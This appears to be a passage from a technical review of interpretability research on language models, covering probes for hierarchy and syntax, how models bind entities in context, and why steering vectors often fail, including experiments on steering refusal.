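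The separate maps don't have to agree. For the Chinese city of Leping, the maps for Llama 3.1 8B gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. For the dolphin, they correctly gave Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but gave fish instead of mammal. These maps recover the links of a tree one level at a time, which doesn't show that the model has a single representation of the whole tree.

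Both scores peaked when the pseudoinverse kept about 150 to 250 of a model's 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. These dimensions differed between domains. Maps from one domain were often fairly accurate in another, but interventions across domains were much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs. A probe could therefore seem to reveal a general code for hierarchy even if the model uses a different code in each domain.

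Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the codes have a similar shape across domains. In plots, the parent vectors clustered by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and then by level within a branch. They also used a topological measure that compares the shapes of two sets of points without matching individual points. The distance between two hierarchical domains was typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. But the noun points were raw hidden states, while the hierarchy points were averages that had passed through the inverted maps, so the processing itself might account for some of the similarity.

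### Concepts as overlapping regions

These methods give each category its own direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead builds categories from attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold. The vectors above the threshold fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap. For example, the overlap of "can fly" and "hunts" includes eagles but excludes doves and wolves. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so the region for a specific concept lies inside the region for a more general one.

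Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a meet (the broadest concept that falls under both) and a join (the narrowest concept that covers both). The proof applies to any set of vectors, including random ones, so the existence of a lattice is not evidence about language models, but a match between the lattice and real categories would be.

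Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition) with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled which concepts had them, so its labelling mistakes were scored as correct answers. Linear probes recovered the labels with average F1 scores of 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions.

To decide whether A is a kind of B, Xiong averages how strongly A has each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that B has strongly. Suppose eagles score 2 on "flies", "has feathers" and "hunts", while birds in general score 2, 2 and −2. Without its normalisation step, the formula gives 0.88 for "an eagle is a bird" and 0.63 for "a bird is an eagle". A distance or a cosine would give both statements the same score.

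With this score, the F1 for recovering WordNet's "is a kind of" links was 57% to 77%. A cruder method based on averages scored 51% to 67%, and did better than Xiong's only for plants in Mistral 7B. This is moderate evidence that attributes carry information about the hierarchy, but both methods fall well short of recovering the hierarchy itself.

The joins look sensible, since the highest-ranked words for "sparrow" and "robin" include "avian" and "songbird". The meets are less convincing. Those for "dog" and "wolf" include "terrier" and "beagle", which are not wolves. This may be because the formula for a meet uses the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute, although something that is both A and B should have all the attributes of each. Under Xiong's definition of the meet as an overlap of regions, the formula would use the larger value.

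### Distance and direction in a sentence

Grammar also has hierarchies. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", "cats" is the subject of "chase", although "cities" is closer to the verb. Linguists represent such links as a tree with a word at each node. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j,

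where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' hidden states.

Flat space can represent any tree exactly if the squared distance between two nodes stands for the number of links between them. If every link has a length of 1 and its own perpendicular direction, the squared distance between the ends of a three-link path is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, by Pythagoras's theorem.

Distances can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one link from the verb in both sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, therefore trained a polar probe, in which distance shows whether two words are related and direction shows how. Links between subjects and verbs should all be parallel to each other and perpendicular to links between objects and verbs.

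The polar probe was trained on sentences from English web text. With this probe, two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 50% for a polar probe applied to an untrained model. The raw hidden states reached 80%, probably because nouns and verbs lie in different regions, which makes many noun-to-verb steps roughly parallel even if the states don't encode grammar. The polar probe recovered 61% of links with the correct type and direction in Mistral 7B, 63% in Llama 2 7B and 70% in BERT-large, an older model that reads text in both directions. For Llama 2, it worked best with 128 dimensions.

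These averages hide large differences between sentences. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that the probes were less accurate when related words were further apart or their links were more deeply nested. At a depth of ten, the probes did about as well as the raw states. Word predictability had little effect, so the probes don't seem to depend on familiar phrases.

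The researchers also built sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The mouse by the cat moves". The polar probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", more often when the nouns were both singular or both plural. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", it did better on the most deeply nested clause, "fox protects", than on the outer clauses, because the two words are adjacent. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may have biased the probe. The model might also represent grammar non-linearly or misread the sentence, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

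### Graphs described in a prompt

A model can learn from training data that Osaka is in Japan, but it has to work out from the prompt that a particular ball is left of a particular plane. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan et al., 2026) tested whether the same code also represents relations given in the prompt. The prompts described the order of variables, the layout of objects, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. Each prompt listed the relations in random order and ended with a question that named all the entities, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?" The probe read the hidden states at these final names, so it couldn't rely on related names being close together in the description.

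In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes worked best around layers 12 to 15. Their distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances, and the correlation for the type of relation was about 0.5 to 0.7. Untrained models scored close to zero. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, scores rose with size. About 32 dimensions gave most of the performance, and two were enough to identify which of two variables was larger.

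The test graphs were new, but most used names from the training set. Replacing these with unfamiliar names lowered the scores considerably, while rewording the relations lowered them less. More entities also made the task harder. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half. The probes therefore generalise beyond the graphs they were trained on, but so far the evidence covers only small graphs.

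The researchers tested whether the model uses this code by adding a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct answer, or subtracting it. This changed how likely the model was to give that answer, most strongly in the middle layers. A more specific test would turn "left of" into "right of" and check whether the model then named the object on the other side. The probes for different domains mostly used separate subspaces, much like the maps of Sakata and colleagues, but the subspaces for spatial layouts and the order of variables overlapped.

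### What flat space cannot hold

Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that a polar code cannot represent some of these graphs faithfully. If m is the step from a person to their mother and f the step to their father, then a person at x has a maternal grandfather at x + m + f and a paternal grandmother at x + f + m. These two different people are at the same point, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

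Like any fixed offset, a polar code can't represent many-to-many relations such as "sibling". The researchers therefore gave this relation no direction and used it only for distances. A similar problem arises in grammar with phrases such as "the big red dog", in which two adjectives have the same relation to one noun.

The distances on a metro map, counted in stops, can be impossible to reproduce exactly in flat space, however many dimensions it has. Suppose stations A, B and C are each one stop from a hub H and two stops from each other. In flat space, A and B can be two units apart while both are one unit from H only if H is exactly halfway between them. The same is true of A and C, so B and C would have to be at the same point.

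The 2026 probe avoids part of this problem because it is trained to get the order of distances right rather than their exact values. If the three stations lie in perpendicular directions from the hub, each is 1 unit from the hub and about 1.4 units from the others, which is the right order. The code can therefore work within a small neighbourhood even when it fails for the whole map.

Metro maps had the lowest scores for relation type, as this limit would suggest. Family trees scored fairly well on type even in the early layers, but probably because names such as "Amelia" and "James" reveal whether a parent is a mother or a father. A low score on a large family tree or metro map could mean that the model does not represent the relations accurately, or only that its representation does not fit the probe's geometry. Diego-Simón and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that probes based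 on hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room for branching trees, might fit better.

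## How do models keep track of who goes with what in a text?

Suppose a prompt begins "Alice lives in Laos, and Bob lives in Peru." To answer a question about Bob, a model has to link him to Peru, not Laos. Keeping track of such links is called the binding problem. The polar probe can recover some relations of this kind from hidden states, but it doesn't show how a model finds the right answer to a question.

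Adding up word vectors can't solve the problem. For the sentence about Alice and Bob, the sum is

Alice + Laos + Bob + Peru,

plus the vectors for the remaining words. If the two countries trade places, the sum is Alice + Peru + Bob + Laos, which is the same vector. It contains the information that these people and countries occur in the text, but not who lives where.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a representation reveals about which features are combined, beyond what it reveals about which features are present. For example, suppose a text pairs Alice and Bob with Laos and Peru, and both possible pairings are equally likely. Someone who knows only the four names is missing one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and the sum of the names' vectors does not provide it.

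The link between France and Paris holds in every text, so a model can learn it in training and store it in its weights, or build the answer into the subject's vector, as in the geometric storage described earlier. Alice's link to Laos holds in only one text, so the model has to work it out while reading and keep it in its hidden states. It can't keep the link at the word "Alice", because "Laos" comes later and information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. An LRE starts from the subject's state, so it would have nothing to extract.

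### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a matching tag, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. If p₁ and p₂ are the tags for people and c₁ and c₂ the tags for countries, the four hidden states are

Alice + p₁, Laos + c₁, Bob + p₂, Peru + c₂.

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

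The experiments used the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A typical prompt said that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. For Bob, it had to use the text to link him to Thailand and recall from training that Thailand's capital is Bangkok.

The researchers couldn't isolate the tags, but they could estimate the difference p₂ − p₁. They subtracted the states of people mentioned first from those of people mentioned second and averaged over 500 samples to cancel out the effects of individual names. Adding this difference to Alice's state and subtracting it from Bob's swaps their tags but leaves their names unchanged. If the model relies on the tags, it should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer matching the original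 text.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because each person's tag matched the original country's again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The test was fairly easy, since the score compared only the two possible answers from the text and corrected for any general preference between them. Even so, this pattern is hard to explain without something like additive tags.

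The tags seem quite general. In texts with three people, tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Points between or beyond two tags also worked as tags if they were far enough apart. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used this kind of structure to read whole statements, such as "Greg is a nurse", from hidden states.

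The tags don't depend on the tokens' positions when the model retrieves the answer. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position signals so that the two people's states appeared to have traded places, the answers barely changed. Later work suggests that the tags record the order in which the pairs were introduced. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), studies commonly find that this order information forms in the middle layers and then moves to the final token.

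In a multiple-choice task, the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu appeared to store each option's letter directly in the state at the end of the option's text, instead of using tags.

### What happens in longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt used texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that order alone explains the answers poorly. In a short example from their paper, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers distinguish three ways in which a model could find "tea":

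- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the drink or food from that group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" to look for the item that belongs to him.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which the model has already picked up and now uses to locate the word in the text.

The reflexive mechanism helps a model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" The state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later in the text. The model can instead store a pointer back to Tim in the state at the first "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can copy that pointer and use it to find Tim.

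All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers needed a case where they would lead to different ones. They ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They then copied the hidden state of the second text's last token into the model's run on the first text, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

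| Information in the copied state | Answer it should produce in the first text |
|---|---|
| Second group | Jam |
| Ann | Ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for groups at the beginning and end, but explained only about 20% of answers for those in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, such as the one before or after. The lexical mechanism compensated mainly when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first.

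Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten tasks. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also reports that, in one of the same models, the positional account works at the edges of a list but much less well in the middle.

The researchers also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 groups. The longer the list, the weaker the positional mechanism became in the middle. Linear probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the hidden states, but had trouble with the middle groups, whose states overlapped, and more so in longer lists. The order tags are therefore linearly readable in short texts, but become harder to tell apart as their number grows.

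To test the reflexive mechanism, Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked whether the copied state contained the answer itself or only a pointer to it. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first text. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the state contained a pointer with nothing to point to in the first text. When they copied the state one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod", so the first result can't be due to a general inability to output words missing from the text.

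To describe how the mechanisms combine, they gave each group i a score:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + a (if i = l) + b (if i = r).

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive information, and w, a and b are weights, with a and b depending on the group. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ also depends on p, so the positional signal can be sharp at the edges and spread out in the middle. For Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A prediction based only on position p scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over many texts, so the 0.95 is not the share of individual answers it gets right.

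These experiments show which signals are present, but give less evidence of how often a model needs each one. In ordinary reading the signals agree, and when the researchers made two of them point to the same item, the model consistently chose it. Errors should be more likely when several signals are weak. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost vanished for every group in the first half of the text except the first. The lexical signal also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

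### An address with two parts

A tag that marks only the person isn't enough if the text gives several facts of the same kind about each person. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. If Jose's tag is attached to both Austin and Berlin, the tag doesn't show which one he lives in. Feng and Steinhardt also tested three-part statements, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", but each statement contains only one possible answer to a question about a hobby. In the tasks of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, each group also has only one item of each kind, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument.

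Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, argue that models solve this with two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Together they work like the row and column of a table:

| | 1: born in | 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Berlin's address is (2, 2). An account based only on pairs of words would link "Jose" to "Berlin" but leave out the second index.

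The researchers generated 1,000 short stories in each of five subject areas. Every story had three entities with four relations each, for a total of 12 attributes. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the researchers took the layer 15 hidden state at each attribute and used it to predict the attribute's entity and relation indices with partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first reduces the data to a few informative directions. Two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit. When they plotted the states along the top two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities ordered along one direction and relations along the other.

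To test whether the models use this grid, the researchers asked analogy questions such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?" They avoided direct questions such as "Where does Jose live now?" because a model could answer those by matching words. In their account, "Perm" supplies relation 2 and "Jose" supplies entity 2, and the model combines them to find the attribute at (2, 2).

They then moved the states of attributes to 10,000 points across the plane of the grid. The plane divided into cells, and the model favoured an attribute most when that attribute's state was in its own cell. Disturbing the states within the plane lowered accuracy sharply, while equally strong disturbances in random directions had little effect. Shifting only the relation index of "Perm" lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the same person's attribute for the next relation. Shifting the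 entity index of "Jose" had the corresponding effect.

If every story lists the same four relations in the same order, the two indices only restate an attribute's position in the story. To test whether the grid was a by-product of this order, Dai and colleagues shuffled the relations for the second and third entities. Regressions trained on the shuffled stories still predicted the indices in the original ones well, with an R² of about 0.8, and vice versa. The indices were also readable in 13 other patterns in which some entities lacked some relations. The relation index reflects meaning as well as order, since attributes were closer together on the grid if their relations had similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking it.

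The evidence for a grid shared across subjects is weaker. A regression trained on stories about cities often failed on stories about other subjects, such as jobs. It worked again after Dai and colleagues added the average difference between the two subjects' states. But they calculated this average separately for each cell, so adding it moves a state to roughly where the regression would place that cell. They acknowledge that these averages may contain some of the index information.

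Their stories also had only three entities, so the results can't show whether the cells become less distinct in longer texts, as the order tags do. They did not study how the grid interacts with lexical or reflexive information. On a dataset of real documents, they could identify the indices only when the text resembled their training examples.

### Linear tags, non-linear matching

Each of these accounts is partly linear. Feng and Steinhardt's tags are vectors that the model adds, and a linear regression can recover Dai and colleagues' indices. Matching two tags, however, is not linear. Suppose the tag is 1 for Alice and Laos and −1 for Bob and Peru. The product of a person's tag and a country's tag is then 1 if they belong together and −1 if they don't. A linear function of the two tags would give the same country the higher score for both people, which is the exclusive-or problem again.

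Attention can supply the product. An attention head multiplies the final token's state by one matrix to get a query vector, and each earlier token's state by another to get a key vector. The score for an earlier token is the dot product of the two:

score = (Qh) · (Kh′),

where h is the state of the final token, h′ is the state of the earlier one, and Q and K are the matrices. If the question is fixed, this is linear in h′. It isn't linear in both states together, because it multiplies them.

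*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of queries and keys that do this matching in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In lists of nine objects and boxes, information about order usually took up two or three dimensions, and information about the object's identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the head's attention from the right box to the other one, and swapping both moved most of it. The two parts did not fully explain the attention scores.

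One dimension would not have been enough to represent the order. If the keys of three boxes are 1, 2 and 3, multiplying them by any single-number query gives the highest score to the first or the last box, never to the second alone. Keys along an arc in two dimensions avoid this problem. For example, with keys (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the query (0.7, 0.7) gives scores of about 0.7, 1 and 0.7, so the second box scores highest.

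Tags also help only if the model keeps the tokens' states separate. Adding up the four tagged states for Alice, Laos, Bob and Peru again gives the same total for both pairings, because the total contains the same names and tags. To store the pairing in a single vector, a network would need products, such as the person's vector multiplied by the country's. This fits what Huang and colleagues found in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. The single token that summarises the image contained less than half of the information about which features belong to the same object, and most of what it contained was quadratic, meaning that a probe had to multiply pairs of coordinates to read it. A probe that used attention over all the patches recovered the information almost perfectly.

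The multiplication doesn't have to come from attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They swapped the tags and measured how often the answer changed to the other attribute. The rate was 100% for a transformer and also for a multilayer perceptron without attention, which received the whole sequence at once. Simple non-linear units can do the matching too. If the two tags, q and t, are each 1 or −1, then

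|q + t| − |q − t| = 2qt,

and two units of the form max(0, x) are enough to compute each absolute value. Li and Webb leave open how their network does it.

The training data mattered more in their experiments. Swapping the tags changed the answer 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five words, but almost always with larger vocabularies. The rate also fell to 44% when each word appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training and the researchers reversed these roles in the test.

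## When do steering vectors fail, and is geometry the reason?

Researchers swap tags to learn how a model works, but they can also change its behaviour without retraining by adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. The vector might represent "positive tone" or "refuses harmful requests". The method relies on a single direction describing the behaviour well enough, and it often fails.

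### How to make a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about impatience. A prompt offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. One copy of the text ends with the impatient answer, "B", and the other with "A". The researcher runs both through the model and records the hidden states at the answer letter, a⁺ and a⁻. With N such pairs, the steering vector is

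s = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

In balanced data, the impatient answer is "A" about as often as "B", so the difference between the letters cancels out of the average. To steer the model, the researcher adds λs to the hidden state at the same layer for each new token, where λ is the steering strength. Because s is also the average impatient state minus the average patient state, λ = 1 moves the average patient state exactly onto the average impatient one.

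A steering vector applies the same idea of a fixed offset to a behaviour. Using one assumes that the same vector suits every input, that the effect grows steadily with λ, and that other features stay unchanged. With a matrix, the offset could vary with the input, but a matrix has millions of entries, and a few hundred pairs are too few to estimate them all well. A single vector is a cruder approximation but is less likely to fit noise.

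### A third of the inputs move the wrong way

Braun tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, political and ethical views, and dangerous tendencies such as a willingness to manipulate people. He made each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, he calculated

m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer,

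and counted the change in m as the effect. If m rises from −2 to −1, the vector has worked as intended, although the model still prefers the other answer.

The vector raised m on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six least steerable behaviours it was around half, about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

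Two geometric measures predicted how well a vector would work. One is how closely the individual differences aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻ point in the same direction as s. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but their larger components cancel, so their average is only (1, 0) and each has a cosine of 0.32 with it.

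Braun's data show this cancellation. A typical difference was about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine with s would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. So even for the most steerable behaviours, the differences do not closely share one direction.

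The other measure is how well s separates the positive states from the negative ones. Braun projected the states onto s and divided the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread around them. Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

But low agreement can occur even when the model represents the behaviour linearly. In the example with (1, 3) and (1, −3), the first coordinate could be impatience and the second the answer letter. Impatience would then be perfectly linear, and the differences would disagree only because the letter has a larger effect on the state. Tan and colleagues, who first documented the wrong-way effects in detail, traced some of them to the model's bias towards particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes".

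Braun also used two standard classifiers to look for better directions. They separated the positive and negative states almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. We can learn little about the model from this, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 states he used to fit the classifiers. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random.

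### Would better examples help?

Braun made the pairs in seven ways to test whether poor examples caused the unreliability. Some included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some included five worked examples, and some left out the final answer. Vectors for the same behaviour differed between methods, with pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. None of the seven methods was clearly better than the rest, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix it.

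The evidence doesn't quite support that, because all seven methods used the same questions, and Braun tested them all in the same format. If the questions measure a behaviour poorly, every method will fail on it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were hard to steer on the same sets of questions, which also fits either explanation.

Agreement between the individual differences can help predict which behaviours are steerable, but increasing it doesn't necessarily make a vector more reliable. In the same comparison, adding instructions to the pairs made the differences agree much more closely. When the pairs had instructions and no final answer, ten pairs were enough for most behaviours to produce a vector whose cosine similarity to the full-data vector was above 0.95. Yet these vectors steered no better. The differences probably agreed partly because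 they all contained the effect of the same instruction.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) reported the main results of these experiments earlier, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They expected the results to hold for other methods that add a vector, including function vectors, but were unsure about methods that use a matrix.

### Small components with large effects

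A vector can also fail because of how later layers respond to it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this response. They chose a target word for each behaviour, such as "Great" for positive tone, and defined the loss L(v) as minus the logarithm of its probability when the vector v is added. For a small change u in the vector,

L(v + u) ≈ L(v) + g · u + ½ uᵀHu,

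where g contains the slopes and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives. If H were zero, the loss would change in proportion to the size of u. Azizi and colleagues call the directions with the most curvature "sharp". They argue that the later layers greatly amplify small changes along these directions, by amounts that vary between inputs. Their remedy is to estimate the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and remove the part of the steering vector that lies along them.

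The removed part usually accounts for 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, which is about 10% to 22% of its length. For example, if a vector has length 10 and the removed part accounts for 4% of the squared length, that part has length 2. The rest has length √(100 − 4), or about 9.8, and still points in almost the same direction as the original.

Removing the sharp part of the steering vectors improved the generated text in all 25 comparisons, which covered three tasks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest differences were in refusals of harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B refused 78% of them without steering. The original vectors were meant to raise this rate but lowered it to between 36% and 44%, while the same vectors without the sharp part raised it to between 88% and 98%. Llama 3.1 8B refused 62% without steering, between 24% and 52% with the original vectors, and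 between 74% and 76% with the sharp part removed. The researchers also tried reversing the sign of the original vectors in four refusal cases, and it was less effective than removing the sharp part in all four.

Azizi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the sharp part alone reverses the intended behaviour. They report this for all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, with reversal rates of 53% to 100%. However, they counted a reversal whenever the unwanted word was more likely than the wanted one, without subtracting the model's preference before steering. A vector with no effect would therefore score 100% if the model already preferred the unwanted word on every prompt. Random vectors scored 60% to 86% in most conditions. The improvement in generated text is much better evidence that the sharp part does harm.

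Poor contrast data could still explain some of it, because the correction may be partly removing sampling error. Azizi and colleagues made each vector from only 20 pairs. Braun found that vectors from so few pairs vary widely and that most behaviours need about 150 pairs for a stable result. Repeating the comparison with a few hundred pairs would help settle this. The correction can also remove too much. For flattery in Llama, it worked best with five directions and did worse with 25.

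### Steering along a curve

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from Wednesday and Thursday, and 0.97 from Tuesday and Friday, so it isn't close to any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight paths with paths along their fitted curve in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They replaced the hidden state with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely near the middle of the straight line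 than any single answer of the right kind.

They also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention, added up over the whole path:

| Concept | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

In a second test, the researchers searched for hidden states that would produce a natural sequence of output probabilities. The search didn't use the fitted curve, but the states it found followed the curve more closely than the straight line did. For weekdays, their R² with the curve was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

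These results apply less to ordinary steering than the comparison suggests. Both paths end at the same point, so a straight vector from Tuesday to Friday still reaches Friday. The paths differ only in the states in between, and the experiments on the model's discrete weekday states suggest that, for weekdays, those may have no meaning in the model. Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced the state instead of adding a vector to it. They did not test behaviours such as refusal or flattery, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether these have a similar geometry.

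Intermediate values do matter for numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the distribution. The researchers then moved hidden states from lists with a mean of 300 halfway towards those from lists with a mean of 700. Both kinds of list had a standard deviation of 100, so the result should have been a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. Moving in a straight line brought the mean to 500 but made the spread much wider. Moving along the fitted curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

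The task itself doesn't require a curve. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number x is

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²),

plus a constant that doesn't depend on x. If σ is fixed, only the first term changes with μ, and it changes linearly. Ignoring the final rescaling, last-layer states that produced exactly these scores could lie on a straight line, and the halfway point would have the right spread. The model's real probabilities must depart from the formula, perhaps for numbers far from the mean, which it rarely has to predict. Sarfati and colleagues also steered by combining probes trained for different means, which preserved the spread only for part of the range, between about 300 and 500.

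When the values have no known order, steering along a curve requires a way to find the curve. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial kernel principal component analysis, which in effect extends the list of coordinates with their products and powers, then keeps the main directions of variation in the longer list. A straight step in this new space corresponds to a curved one in the original. The method adds a vector in the new space, translates the result approximately back to the original, and restores the part of the hidden state that the new space left out.

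On artificial data with curvature set between 0.1 and 20, the method consistently outperformed a straight vector only when the curvature was above 8. At lower curvature, it brought no reliable gain, and a straight vector was sometimes better. The two methods are also hard to compare at equal strength, because a step of length 10 in the new space is not equivalent to a step of length 10 in the original.

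Raval and colleagues report that their method also beat straight vectors on several behaviours in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. To show that the cause was geometry, they fitted a surface to the hidden states and divided the distance along it by the straight-line distance between the same points. The ratio was often well above 1, which they take as evidence of curvature. But they measured the straight-line distance in a compressed version of the data, so even a flat surface would have a ratio of 3 if the compression shrank all distances by a factor of 3. A high ratio therefore shows that distances were distorted, but not necessarily that the surface is curved.

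### How much does geometry explain?

For values such as days, ages and the mean of a distribution, the evidence that geometry explains steering failures is fairly strong. Researchers know the order of the values, have found the curves they lie on, and have shown that moving a state off the curve changes the output. The problem is worse when one vector is used from several starting points. On the weekday circle, the step from Tuesday to Friday should take Wednesday three days forward to Saturday, but adding it to Wednesday's state gives a point outside the circle whose nearest day is Friday.

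The case that geometry explains the failures is much weaker for refusal, flattery and most other behaviours people want to steer. Nobody has shown that these behaviours lie on known curves, and scattered differences can also come from answer letters, ambiguous questions or too few pairs. Braun's comparison of prompts makes badly worded examples a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out bad questions. The results of Azizi and colleagues suggest a different kind of geometry, in which the direction for a behaviour may be right but later layers respond too strongly to a small part of the vector.

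A vector can also fail because it encodes something that the model doesn't use. The smallest Othello model had a readable board state that didn't affect its moves, and Qwen3 14B had directions that identified groups of organisms well but seldom changed its answers. In such cases, the positive and negative states should separate well along the vector even though steering does little. For Braun's least steerable behaviours, the states mostly separate poorly, so unused features are unlikely to be the main problem there, though they may be elsewhere.

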